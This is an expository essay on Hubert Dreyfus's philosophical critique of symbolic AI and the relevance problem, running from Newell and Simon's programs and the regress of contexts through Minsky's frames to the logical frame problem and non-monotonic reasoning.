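# Dreyfus's Critique of Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Relevance

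## What was the artificial intelligence that Dreyfus criticised?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who argued, from the mid-1960s until his death, that computers could not tell which facts matter in a situation, at least when programmed with the methods that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers then used. Most writers now call those methods symbolic AI. Dreyfus drew his objections from a strand of European philosophy that few computer scientists had read.

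The difficulty Dreyfus had in mind appears even in a task as small as fetching a cup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that has to take a tea-cup out of a cupboard. The robot keeps its knowledge as a long list of sentences about such things as where the cup is, how warm the room is, what the date is and what colour the tea-pot is. Once the robot has lifted the cup out, it must change the sentence about the cup's location, but it can keep the one about the temperature. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot must also change the sentence about the spoon's location, even though its task did not mention the spoon. A robot with forty sentences could check them all, but one that knew as much as an adult could hardly do so every time it moved an arm. Which changes matter also depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to notice that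 the cup is now within reach of the tea-pot, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to notice that the patch of shelf under the cup is now bare.

People do this without noticing. They see the spoon, or hear it rattle, and don't think about the date. A programmer, however, must specify how the robot is to find the facts that bear on an action, including in situations that nobody foresaw. The relevance problem is how a system picks out, from everything it knows or perceives, what bears on the present situation.

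### Symbols, rules and search

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit, sentence-like symbols and reasons by applying stated rules to them. The philosopher John Haugeland later named it "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. Its leading early figures were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. According to Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, Newell and Simon had concluded by 1955 that a computer's strings of bits could stand for features of the real world as easily as for numbers.

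In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) gave the idea its general form. Symbols are physical patterns that combine into expressions, and a machine has processes that create, alter, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the machine affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Such an expression is a representation, an internal state that the machine uses in place of the thing it stands for. Newell and Simon proposed that a system of this kind has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that anything intelligent, people included, would prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any large enough symbol system could be organised to be intelligent. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis and said that it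 could be false.

The rules in such a system operate on the shape of a symbol, regardless of its meaning. The philosopher Brey (2001) explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* that a computer processes the symbol "dog" according to its form, without any insight into what a dog is. This approach was attractive because, if thinking could proceed by form alone, a machine could do it.

One of the first programs to put this into practice was the Logic Theorist. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that in 1957 it proved 38 of 52 theorems taken from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. A machine proves a theorem by searching for a sequence of steps that leads to it. Several rules may apply to the starting expression, each produces a new expression, and several rules apply to each of those. With ten options at every step,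 there are a million paths after six steps. An exhaustive search will find a short proof if there is one, but it soon becomes too slow to use. Newell and Simon had noticed that students working on logic problems took shortcuts that often helped and sometimes failed, such as trying to replace a longer expression with a shorter one. They wrote similar rules of thumb, called heuristics, into the program to decide which paths to try.

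The heuristics achieved less here than it might seem. Dreyfus pointed out that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without using any heuristics. Newell and Simon could reply that they wanted to know how a mathematician finds a proof without knowing beforehand whether one exists, and that speed was never their purpose.

Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, was meant to carry the method beyond logic. They explained it with a domestic example, which Dreyfus (1972) quotes at length in *What Computers Can't Do*. A father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and his car changes distance. The car won't start and needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the shop that he needs one, so he telephones. The program works the same way.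 At each stage it compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that type. If something blocks the operation, removing the obstacle becomes the new problem. This procedure, called means-ends analysis, allowed the program to work out how to get three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals eating the missionaries.

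The nursery-school story, however, leaves out everything irrelevant to the solution, along with some things that might have been relevant, such as a neighbour with a car or the possibility of walking. Brey's example of a driver who has locked the keys in the car outside a supermarket is closer to ordinary life. The driver's goal could be to recover the keys, to drive the car or just to get home. A window left ajar or a wire hanger in the street becomes relevant only when the driver sees a use for it. The General Problem Solver started work only after a person had chosen the goal and the relevant facts.

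### Simon's predictions

None of this dampened the mood of the field. On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The published text, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, presents the content as the joint work of both men. Simon told his audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and he made four predictions for the following ten years:

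- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

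The deadline was therefore November 1967. In 1965 Dreyfus suggested that AI researchers meet on the tenth anniversary to measure their vision against reality. Seven years later he noted that the anniversary had passed without anyone mentioning it.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had announced that Herbert Gelernter's geometry program had found a new proof that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed. Dreyfus found that the theorem was the *pons asinorum*, the elementary result that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and that Pappus of Alexandria had given the same proof in about AD 300.

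Simon's missed deadlines show that he misjudged the pace of progress, but not that the field would fail. Dreyfus recognised this. He compared the optimists to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon, a comparison that works only if the field faced a barrier that more of the same work could not overcome. To show that there was such a barrier, he needed an argument about what the programs lacked.

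### How Dreyfus came to the subject

Dreyfus first encountered artificial intelligence through his students while teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalled that students from MIT's AI laboratory would come to his course on Heidegger and tell him that philosophers had spent two thousand years in their armchairs without understanding intelligence, whereas the laboratory was now succeeding. His brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND, which hired Dreyfus through him to assess Newell and Simon's research. Dreyfus later gave 1963 as the year of the invitation, but his resulting paper grew out of a talk at RAND in August 1964, and accounts usually date the start of his work there to that summer.

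RAND released that paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965, over the objections of Newell and Simon. *What Computers Can't Do* followed in 1972 and made Dreyfus internationally known. He published *Mind over Machine* with Stuart in 1986 and a revised edition of the 1972 book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in 1992. In the 2007 paper, he criticised researchers who had taken his side, arguing that their supposedly Heideggerian machines also fell short. He died on 22 April 2017.

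### What he took from philosophy

Dreyfus recognised an old philosophy in Newell and Simon's work. Plato had required that anyone who knows something be able to state it in explicit definitions, so a cook who works by taste has no knowledge. Hobbes had said that reasoning is reckoning. Leibniz granted that the skills of the trades were mostly unwritten, but thought they could be written down, since a practice "is at bottom just another theory more complex and particular". On Dreyfus's reading, AI researchers had turned this rationalist tradition into a research programme without realising it. He thought the tradition was mistaken, for reasons he found in Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein.

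Dreyfus took from Heidegger the idea that we first meet things as things to use. A carpenter at work just uses her hammer, without first perceiving an object of a certain weight and shape and then assigning it the function of hammering. The hammer makes sense to her through the nails, the boards, the house she is building and her own skill. Heidegger called this way of being "readiness-to-hand". Brey adds that if an intruder came in, she might see the same hammer as a weapon. Dreyfus concluded that a programmer who enters "function: hammering" in a database has only added another fact, and the program still has to work out when that fact matters.

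Merleau-Ponty supplied an account of perception and the body, in which we grasp a whole before we pick out its parts, and the whole determines how the parts look. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who believes the apple is wax and like moisture to someone who believes it is fresh. In Dreyfus's best example, a person reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake. The first mouthful tastes of neither, and the flavours make sense only once the drinker thinks of milk. The body's skills work in a similar way. They are know-how, which people show by acting well and need not be able to state as rules. In the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus*, his colleague Hans Sluga treats the priority of knowing how over knowing that as central to Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger. This reverses Plato's view, because it makes the cook's knowledge basic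 and the written recipe dependent on it.

Wittgenstein contributed the point that a rule does not determine how it should be applied. Brey illustrates this with the word "hot". A program might have one rule that "hot" means high in temperature and another that it means peppery. It then needs a further rule for choosing between them, perhaps that "hot" means peppery where the text has mentioned a spicy dish. But someone writing about a Mexican dinner may well say that the plate is hot, meaning its temperature, so the further rule needs exceptions, and the exceptions need rules of their own. Dreyfus made an argument with the same structure about situations, called the regress of contexts. He argued that a program could recognise a context only by features already identified as relevant in some wider context.

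Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty were describing experience, and they are persuasive about what people notice themselves doing, but such descriptions are weaker evidence about mechanism. The carpenter finds no rules when she reflects on her hammering, but her brain may still follow some. Newell and Simon said that much must have happened in their own subjects that the subjects neither reported nor knew about. Dreyfus answered that their only evidence for these hidden steps was that their theory required them. That was a fair reply in 1965, but it shifts the burden of proof to Newell and Simon without showing that the steps did not occur.

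### Three questions

Much of the later dispute comes from confusing three questions about a machine: whether it can perform a task, whether it performs the task as people do, and whether it understands what it is doing.

In 1965 Dreyfus began by asking how far one could program a digital computer to do the simple things that children and some animals do, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns. He set aside whether robots could fall in love or be conscious. He accepted Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a human being in typed conversation, as a goal for researchers and a criterion for their critics. He limited his claim to digital computers running programs of the kind he had studied. An embodied artificial agent made of components sufficiently like ours seemed to him possible in principle.

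Newell and Simon cared most about whether a program works the way people do. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell's aim from the autumn of 1955 was to understand the human mind by simulating it. He and Simon therefore compared the steps of the General Problem Solver with what a person said while thinking aloud about the same logic problem. They matched only in part. At one point the person applied two forms of a rule together, while the program took them one at a time. At another the person went back and corrected an earlier move, and Newell and Simon conceded: "Nothing exists in the program that corresponds to this." They proposed giving the program a little hindsight, but Dreyfus saw signs of a different kind of thinking. A few mismatches with one person's report count against the program as a model of that person, but they don't show that no program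 could solve the problem in some other way. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, did not claim that his programs copied human thought. To refute him, Dreyfus had to make the stronger case that some human knowledge cannot be put into formal rules, whether or not people use such rules themselves.

A program might solve a problem, even in steps that look human, without understanding the symbols it handled. Dreyfus nevertheless came to think that solving problems and understanding were connected. In his view, people pick out what is relevant because they have bodies, needs and concerns that make things matter to them. He thought a machine without these would eventually fail at the task unless someone had simplified the situation for it beforehand. A machine that coped with situations nobody had simplified, without a body or needs, would refute this claim, but one could still ask whether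 the machine understood anything.

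## Why did Dreyfus think a program could not tell what is relevant?

In 1965 Dreyfus surveyed game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. In each field he found something that people did without effort but that programs either did badly or left to their programmers. He thought all these gaps arose because a digital computer works step by step on separate, unambiguous pieces of information, while people often do not. In 1972 he added a more general argument about relevance, the regress of contexts.

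### Zeroing in and counting out

Newell and Simon recorded a chess player thinking aloud. The player noticed that his opponent's rook had no defender, then worked through possibilities such as pushing a pawn or the bishop retreating. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out", because the player goes through moves and replies one at a time, much as a computer does. But the player began counting out only after he had noticed the rook, or "zeroed in" on it, as Dreyfus put it. Newell and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers well under a hundred positions before moving. That is too few for the player to have found the rook by checking every piece and everything that might defend it.

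Dreyfus explained how a chess player zeroes in on part of the board by what he called fringe consciousness, a vague awareness of things outside the focus of attention that still affects how the focus looks. To people who know a house, its front looks thicker than a façade because they are dimly aware of the rooms behind it. In the same way, a player's dim awareness of the rest of the board can make one corner look weak or promising before the player has examined it.

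Simon could answer that the player had searched the whole board unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that if unconscious counting is fast and accurate, the player has no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting at the rook, and that if it is inaccurate, doing the same thing consciously has no obvious advantage. This reply is not decisive, since a fast, rough search could pick out a few candidates for a slower, more exact search to check. But the player's report does show that zeroing in on the rook is a different task from counting out the moves that follow, and the chess programs of 1965 had no good way of zeroing in.

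Problem solving also depends on telling the essential from the inessential. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had devised a planning method for logic problems. It ignored unimportant differences between expressions, solved the simplified problem, and used that solution as a guide to the original. The logic had twelve rules for transforming expressions. The three men classed eight as essential because they made large changes, such as turning "P or P" into "P", and four as inessential because they made small ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". Dreyfus pointed out that they had done this sorting themselves before the program began. A second program that did the sorting would need its own way of telling essential from inessential operations, and so would any program that planned for that one.

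The third ability, ambiguity tolerance, is the ability to make words only as exact as the purpose at hand requires. "Stand near me" means one thing when said to a child in a crowd and another when said to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, where a mile away may be quite near. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, gave a harder example, the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story where Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen because they know the rough sizes of toy boxes and writing pens. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translating machine would need an unlimited encyclopedia.

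Minsky replied that a program could have enough everyday geometry to know that a box does not fit inside a fountain pen. Dreyfus answered in 1972 that if someone in a James Bond film whispers that the box is in the pen, the pen may well be a fountain pen. Relative sizes settle the meaning only in a normal situation, so adding facts would not be enough. The program would also have to know what kind of situation it was dealing with.

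### The four assumptions

The 1972 book also asks why researchers stayed so confident while their programs disappointed them. Dreyfus thought that they took four things for granted.

The biological assumption is that the brain, at some level, works through on/off operations as a digital computer does. Dreyfus left this question to neurophysiologists but thought their evidence went against it. A neuron either fires or does not, but that makes the brain digital only if each pulse counts as a step in the processing. If the rate of firing carries the information, the brain works more like an analogue device, which operates with continuous quantities. He added that even a digital brain might be a large array of randomly connected neurons, which a computer could simulate but which would not contain the kind of program Simon and Minsky were writing.

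The psychological assumption is that the mind processes bits of information by following formal rules, whether or not the thinker notices. Newell and Simon relied on it when they offered their programs as theories of human thought. Dreyfus found the evidence weak because one program matched only one person's report, on a problem chosen to suit it, and even then there were five exceptions. He also did not accept that the brain must follow rules simply because it is a physical system that processes information. A computer could use a long series of steps to calculate how a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, but the solution itself does not go through those steps.

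A researcher who, like Minsky, does not aim to copy human thought can drop both of these assumptions and still hope to build an intelligent machine. Such a project needs only what Dreyfus called the epistemological assumption, that rules can express all orderly behaviour and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce it. Dreyfus replied that physics and linguistics seemed to support this assumption but did not. Physics has laws for the motion of bodies, but AI programs were supposed to work with facts about the world, and none solved equations for the movements of a human body. Noam Chomsky's linguistics has rules that determine which sentences are grammatical, but he deliberately left out how speakers use a sentence on a particular occasion. In a conversation about promising authors, for example, someone can say "The idea is in the pen" and be understood, even though the sentence sounds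 odd. Dreyfus doubted that any rule covered such cases. His main objection was that applying rules requires further rules.

The ontological assumption is that everything in the world that intelligence has to deal with consists of separate facts that can be stated without reference to any situation. Minsky estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand of these facts to behave sensibly in ordinary life and perhaps a million for great intelligence, and he invited unconvinced readers to multiply by ten. Dreyfus objected that everyday facts can't be separated from one another or from their situations. John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, had used "being at home" as an example of a fact that a program could record about a person. But a person can be at home while standing in the garden, or be inside a house they own and not be at home because their furniture hasn't arrived.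 Even a chair is a chair only in relation to people who get tired, have bodies that bend in certain places, and customarily use furniture.

Dreyfus aimed his relevance argument at the epistemological and ontological assumptions. Refuting the biological and psychological assumptions would show only that programs don't resemble people, and a machine might still find what is relevant in its own way. But if people do judge relevance by following unconscious rules, Dreyfus is wrong, because rules would then be enough. The epistemological and ontological assumptions also depend on each other, because a program's rules have to start from something. If the world supplies facts that need no interpretation, the program can start with those. If every fact needs interpreting, the program must have rules for that too.

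### The regress of contexts

The argument's immediate target was a proposal by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written a program that conversed in English. Weizenbaum saw that words get their meaning from the context of a conversation, and he suggested arranging contexts in a tree, with the broadest at the top and narrower ones branching off below. Dreyfus asked how a program would know where in the tree it was. In steps, his argument is this:

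1. To act sensibly in an everyday situation, a system must select, from an indefinitely large number of facts, those that bear on the situation, and must interpret them.
2. No fact is relevant in every situation or has the same significance in every situation. The context determines both.
3. The system must therefore recognise the context before it can select and interpret the facts.
4. A program is not already involved in a situation, so it can recognise a context only by that context's features.
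5. Indefinitely many features might help to identify a context, and each might belong to several contexts. Only a wider context can determine which features count and what they mean.
6. The program must therefore recognise the wider context first, and it faces the same task there.

On these premises, the program never reaches a context from which it could begin.

Dreyfus denied that any fact is always relevant. The weight of the pieces in a chess set, for example, has no bearing on what move to make, but it may matter to a manufacturer of chess sets. Recognizing a context also requires knowing the wider context it belongs to. Suppose that a program has to tell an academic discussion from a meeting of conspirators. People's clothes and actions may help it decide, while the number of insects in the room and the shape of the clouds at noon will not. This is because both gatherings are social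 occasions, so the program must already know that it is dealing with one. Social occasions are in turn part of human activity, which is part of human life.

Weizenbaum's solution was to start at the top, with the culture the speakers share. Dreyfus agreed that something like an ultimate context exists, but he denied that a program could recognise it by its features. People take human life for granted because they live it, rather than identifying it by checking for signs. Any features they listed as important would already reflect their concerns.

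### A birthday party

In 1974 Minsky proposed that a program should store ready-made contexts, which he called frames. A frame describes a typical situation and includes default facts that apply unless the program receives contrary information. The term is unrelated to the frame problem. Minsky's frame for a children's birthday party, for example, includes a cake, candles, games, and a present that a guest buys and that the host should like.

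In one short story, Jane gets an invitation to Jack's birthday party and wonders whether he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, and it makes no sound. Readers understand that Jane can't afford the kite, although the story never mentions buying it or its price. A program with the party frame could reach the same conclusion, because the frame connects parties with presents and presents with buying.

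In the story, however, the program can select a frame from the words "birthday party". A robot that comes through a door has no such cue. It may detect candles, coloured paper, a radiator, six people and a temperature of twenty-one degrees. The candles could also belong to a church service, a restaurant or a power cut. The robot would need a frame for social occasions to attend to the candles rather than the radiator and to take them as birthday candles, and it would have to select that frame too. Dreyfus made this point in 2007 by comparing a party with a restaurant meal. A program must distinguish the two before it can work out that gifts matter at the party and money at the restaurant, and he thought it could do so only with further frames for recognising which frame was relevant.

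Minsky had described a way around this, in which a program could try a frame, check how well it fitted, and replace it with a similar one if the fit was poor. The candles suggest a party, the party frame predicts a cake, and a cake on the table supports the guess. The program would then not have to settle either the context or its features first. Dreyfus knew that people understand things in roughly this way, and he wrote that we use the words to understand the situation as much as we use the situation to understand the words. But he believed that a digital computer had to split this process into separate steps and fix the context before interpreting anything in it.

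This is the weakest step in the argument. A computer does carry out separate operations, but it can revise its guesses about the context and the features in turn until they agree. In 1965 Dreyfus described the same mutual dependence as a circle. To define exactly when a chess piece is in danger, one must consider which side has the initiative and whether either can force checkmate, but defining those requires saying which pieces are in danger. He noted that people avoid the circle by making "danger" only as precise as the move requires. A program can do something similar by starting from a rough estimate and improving it.

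Going back and forth thus answers the regress as Dreyfus stated it, but it leaves Minsky's program with a different problem, because someone has to choose the frames and the features that suggest them. If a candle sets fire to the curtains at a party, the way out and the nearest water matter, but a description of a typical party includes neither.

### A racing bet

A frame tells a program what to expect, but Dreyfus chose an example, betting on horses, in which the decisive fact may be one that nobody would have thought to expect. A program could use the horse's age, the jockey and past results, and he granted that with these alone it might do better than the average handicapper, a person who predicts race results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner. A program that examined every such possibility would never finish, and one that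 left them out would sometimes lose to a person with the same information. Choosing some of the excluded possibilities at random would not help, because the program would first need a list of them or a routine for generating them.

The 1972 book adds a more careful version by the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which the jockey's mother died yesterday. A program may well contain the information that people often do less than their best after a close relative dies, but nobody will have labelled it "horse racing", since it could matter in many contexts. If the program instead retrieves everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, it will include facts about centaurs. It could also test each fact about the jockey for its effect on the race, but then it would have to test even his second cousin's election as dogcatcher before ruling it out.

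The regress appears when the program tries to limit the search. Suppose it uses the context "horse race" to select facts about fitness and motivation. That works if the race is honest, but if it is fixed, the important question is who has bet on which horse, and the jockey's grief may not matter. The program must therefore find out whether the race is honest, perhaps from a strange movement in the odds. But odds move for many reasons, and to work out why they moved this time, the program needs to know about this racecourse, these owners and how people cheat.

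Dreyfus conceded that human handicappers don't know everything either, but they can recognise that such a fact is relevant if they come across it. A program could therefore equal them without searching through all possible facts about allergies and funerals. It would only have to read the obituary, as a person does, and see that it bears on the bet. But it would still need some way of telling whether whatever it happened to read was relevant.

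According to Taylor, the handicapper wants to pick a winner and knows what it is to strain for something and fail, so the death stands out as a danger from the start. On this account, having a concern already means seeing one's surroundings in terms of that concern, so there is no need for a separate step of selecting the relevant facts. This describes the handicapper's experience very well. But, as with the carpenter who notices no rules while she hammers, it does not explain what in the handicapper's brain makes the obituary stand out.

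### Micro-worlds

Programmers of the period could avoid the regress by working in a micro-world, an artificial domain in which the designer has fixed in advance everything that could be relevant. The best-known was the blocks world of Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970. It contained a simulated table with coloured blocks and pyramids, which a user could tell the program in English to move. Only their colour, size, shape and position could matter, whereas a real block might also matter because it was a present or evidence in a trial.

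Researchers hoped to enlarge micro-worlds and eventually join them together. Dreyfus argued in 1979 that micro-worlds were not small parts of the everyday world. Even business, which looks like a limited subject, involves promises, trust, property and family quarrels, and people who understand it draw on their understanding of the rest of life. A micro-world has no such connections, because its designer removed them to make the program possible. If that is right, success in a micro-world of blocks is no evidence that a larger version of the same method would work in the everyday world.

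### Rules for applying rules

The regress of contexts concerns facts, and a parallel regress concerns rules. A program with rules for grammar and word meanings must also determine which rule applies on a given occasion, as Brey's example of the hot plate showed. Dreyfus followed Wittgenstein in asking whether the program does this using another rule. If so, it needs a further rule for applying that one, and so on without end.

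People can speak, so at some point they must stop interpreting rules and simply apply them. Dreyfus observed that Wittgenstein and the computer theorists agreed on this but disagreed about where it happens. Wittgenstein thought there was no fixed stopping point. People add as many rules as the task demands, and then the right way to follow them is obvious. Traffic regulations, for example, do not prescribe every movement of every driver, and nobody thinks them defective for that. In a computer, the stopping point is physical. The machine reacts to a hole in a punched card, with no rule about holes to interpret. Dreyfus compared this to a young herring gull, whose feeding behaviour starts when it sees a red spot.

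The regress of rules therefore shows that a machine's rules must finally rest on fixed reactions to fixed signals. It does not show that a rule-following machine can never get started, since every working computer does. The remaining question is whether fixed reactions, with enough rules on top of them, can produce the flexibility that people show in language and elsewhere. Dreyfus thought they could not, and he admitted that his evidence on this point, taken from how people experience speaking and acting, was plausible but not conclusive.

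### Laws of behaviour

Alan Turing had foreseen an objection of this kind in 1950. It holds that no set of rules can lay down what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and that people are therefore not machines. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consult and obey, from laws of behaviour, which are true of a person's body or actions whether or not the person knows them. Even if there are no complete rules of conduct, there may still be complete laws of behaviour.

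Dreyfus accepted this as an answer to the objection that Turing had considered. But he argued that describing behaviour by a law is different from producing it by consulting a rule. The planets move according to differential equations without solving them. Similarly, a cyclist about to fall to one side shifts weight to recover. An observer could describe this with the rule that the cyclist should ride in a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The rule describes what the cyclist achieves but does not explain how.

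That distinction is a problem for Newell and Simon, who claimed that people use the rules. It is less of a problem for Minsky, who could say that a machine might ride by the formula even if nobody else does, so Dreyfus needed a further argument. He granted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, and that a computer could in principle reproduce what the brain does by solving the equations. But such a computer would be working with information about chemicals and electrical signals, and AI researchers wanted programs that worked with information about tables, jockeys and parties. The laws of physics do not guarantee that there are laws at this second level.

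He also suggested that simulating a brain might be physically impossible, citing Hans Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second per gram of its mass. This adds little to his argument, because the limit also applies to living systems, so a brain already works within it, and Dreyfus gave no estimate to show that a simulation would exceed it.

Dreyfus's answer to Turing leaves open a possibility between simulating chemistry and stating rules about parties. A computer could simulate a network of simple units using explicit rules only for how each unit responds to the others. None of these rules would mention candles or jockeys, yet the network as a whole might respond to them appropriately. His remark about randomly connected neurons shows that he knew of this possibility, and neither regress excludes it.

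### A proof or a diagnosis?

Dreyfus was inconsistent about how much he had shown. In 1965 he conceded that it is hard to prove in advance that AI research must fail, and he based much of his case on AI's record of early success followed by stagnation. In his 1972 book he raised an objection in principle and concluded that nobody can program the human form of life. Yet he also wrote there that only experiment can determine how far better machines and cleverer methods will go.

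The regress of contexts is a proof only if nothing can end the regress. Dreyfus considered two ways it could end. One is that some facts have the same relevance and meaning in all situations. He replied that nobody had found any such facts. That is a reasonable challenge to a programmer who relies on them, but it does not prove that they can't exist.

It would also end if the system began with built-in reactions and then learned. Babies respond from birth to nipples and smiles, and Dreyfus allowed that giving a machine such reflexes and letting it learn "might be a way out". But he noted that nobody in AI was trying this, since researchers wanted a fully formed adult intelligence from the start. He also saw a dilemma about learning. If the child only ever acquires more complicated fixed reactions, we have no explanation of an adult's flexibility. If the child already interprets things in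 context, we have assumed what we wanted to explain.

The dilemma leaves out gradual change, in which a learner's reactions come to depend on more and more of the surroundings until an observer would call them sensitive to context. The learner need not enter a situation from outside at any single moment. If the dilemma were sound, it would also seem to show that children can't learn, which is absurd. Dreyfus answered that a child is in a situation from the beginning because it has a body and needs, so it never faces a mass of neutral facts. That may be true of children, but the regress does not establish that every learner must start with a body and needs.

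Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, had made a harsher form of this complaint in 1968 in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a reply to the RAND paper. He argued that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Papert wrote before the regress of contexts appeared in print, and the regress is a better argument than the one he criticized. But its treatment of learning is open to the same charge.

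The argument is much stronger as a diagnosis. It explains why a program that stores explicit facts and contexts can perform well where its designer has settled what matters and fail elsewhere. It also explains why adding facts can make the failure worse, since each new fact is one more thing to consider. The argument also predicts that such programs will not become general by accumulating more facts and contexts, which experiments can test.

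### Three claims

Dreyfus's writings contain three different claims about relevance, and an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the others:

- Claim A: explicit rules and facts cannot capture relevance.
- Claim B: no system of representations can capture relevance.
- Claim C: only a being with a body, needs and a culture like ours can judge relevance as we do.

The two regresses support claim A. They concern programs that must use stated facts and rules to find the right one among other stated facts and rules. Jerry Fodor, who rejected most of Dreyfus's philosophy, later reached a similar difficulty, starting from the idea that anything a person believes may turn out to be relevant to anything else.

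Claim B covers much more, because a representation need not be a sentence or a rule. A network could learn internal states that stand for things without anyone having written them down. Dreyfus already leans towards claim B in the 1972 book, where he writes that the meaningful things we live among are not a model stored in the mind but "the world itself". A person who was once hurt on a street corner finds the corner threatening without having to look up a record of the injury. But this again describes how things appear to the person, and a stored trace may make the corner look threatening. Dreyfus did not argue for claim B at length until 2007.

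In Claim C, Dreyfus went beyond the failure of a method and described what success would require. He made this claim because he thought human needs do not work like a list of goals. A program can check a table of objectives at intervals to measure its progress. A person's concerns, he thought, shape what the person notices at every moment, and people often discover their concerns only by satisfying them. Someone who falls in love did not need that particular person beforehand, but afterwards does, and sees many other things differently as a result.

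A program built from hand-written facts and rules would refute claims A and B if it could cope with situations it had not been prepared for. A system that did this with learned representations would refute claim B but not claim A. Claim C is harder to test because "as we do" has two meanings. If it means reaching the judgements that people reach, a machine with no body or needs could refute the claim by its performance. If it means that things must matter to the machine as they matter to us, performance alone could not show whether the claim is true.

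## What is the frame problem in logic, and has it been solved?

While Dreyfus was criticising symbolic AI from outside the field, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) met a similar difficulty within it. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, they wanted a robot to use formal logic to deduce what would be true after it acted. They found that a statement of what an action changes implies nothing about what the action leaves unchanged. In *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy (1986) defined the frame problem as "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs". Philosophers also use the name for a wider problem about relevance, so it helps to call the original the logical frame problem.

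### The chair that might change colour

Most facts about a room hold only for a time. McCarthy and Hayes therefore used a form of logic called the situation calculus, which labels each changeable fact with the situation in which it holds, where a situation is a snapshot of the world. An action leads from one situation to the next, so a robot can describe the result of a plan by starting from the present situation and applying the actions in order.

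The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two rules. After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour, and after someone moves an object to a place, it is in that place. Suppose a red chair is in the house, and a robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The robot can deduce that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is still blue. The painting rule covers only the situation right after the painting, and the moving rule doesn't mention colour. Both rules would still be true in a world where chairs turned green whenever anyone moved them, and a deduction has to hold in every world that fits the premises.

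The obvious remedy is to add what McCarthy and Hayes called frame axioms. One would state that an object keeps its colour when someone moves it, and another that an object stays where it is when someone paints it. With these two axioms, the robot can deduce that the chair in the garden is blue.

Each frame axiom covers all objects, so adding chairs to a house doesn't require more axioms. But the designer needs one for almost every pairing of an action with a property, which means nearly M × N axioms for M actions and N properties. With 20 actions and 50 properties, if each action changes two properties, 960 of the 1,000 pairings need a frame axiom. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in the textbook *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, put the figure at about twice the product, because the designer must also state that what was false stays false. They point out that an object keeps its colour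 when someone opens a door, makes linguini or elects a new prime minister of Canada, and that each action would need its own axiom.

Without such axioms, even a simple plan fails. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, describes a robot that has to put block A on block C. Block B is on A, and nothing is on C. The robot can prove that taking B off A leaves A free to move. But it can put A on C only if C is still clear, and it cannot prove that because it has no rule for how taking B off A affects C.

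### Why a general rule doesn't fit

A designer would like to replace the list with one rule, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common-sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express this rule because classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that already follows.

Suppose the designer writes that moving an object never changes its colour, and later remembers that a robot can move a red chair into a vat of paint. Adding this fact does not cancel the earlier conclusion that the chair keeps its colour, so the robot can now prove both that the chair is still red and that it isn't. The designer could instead list the exceptions in the rule, but then the designer would have to think of them all, and the robot would have to prove that none of them applied before concluding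 that an object had kept its colour.

People can drop a conclusion when they learn something new. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of a student who meets an adviser on Thursdays. The student assumes that next Thursday will be normal and expects a meeting, but drops that conclusion on learning that the adviser will be away. A logic is called non-monotonic if new premises can remove old conclusions.

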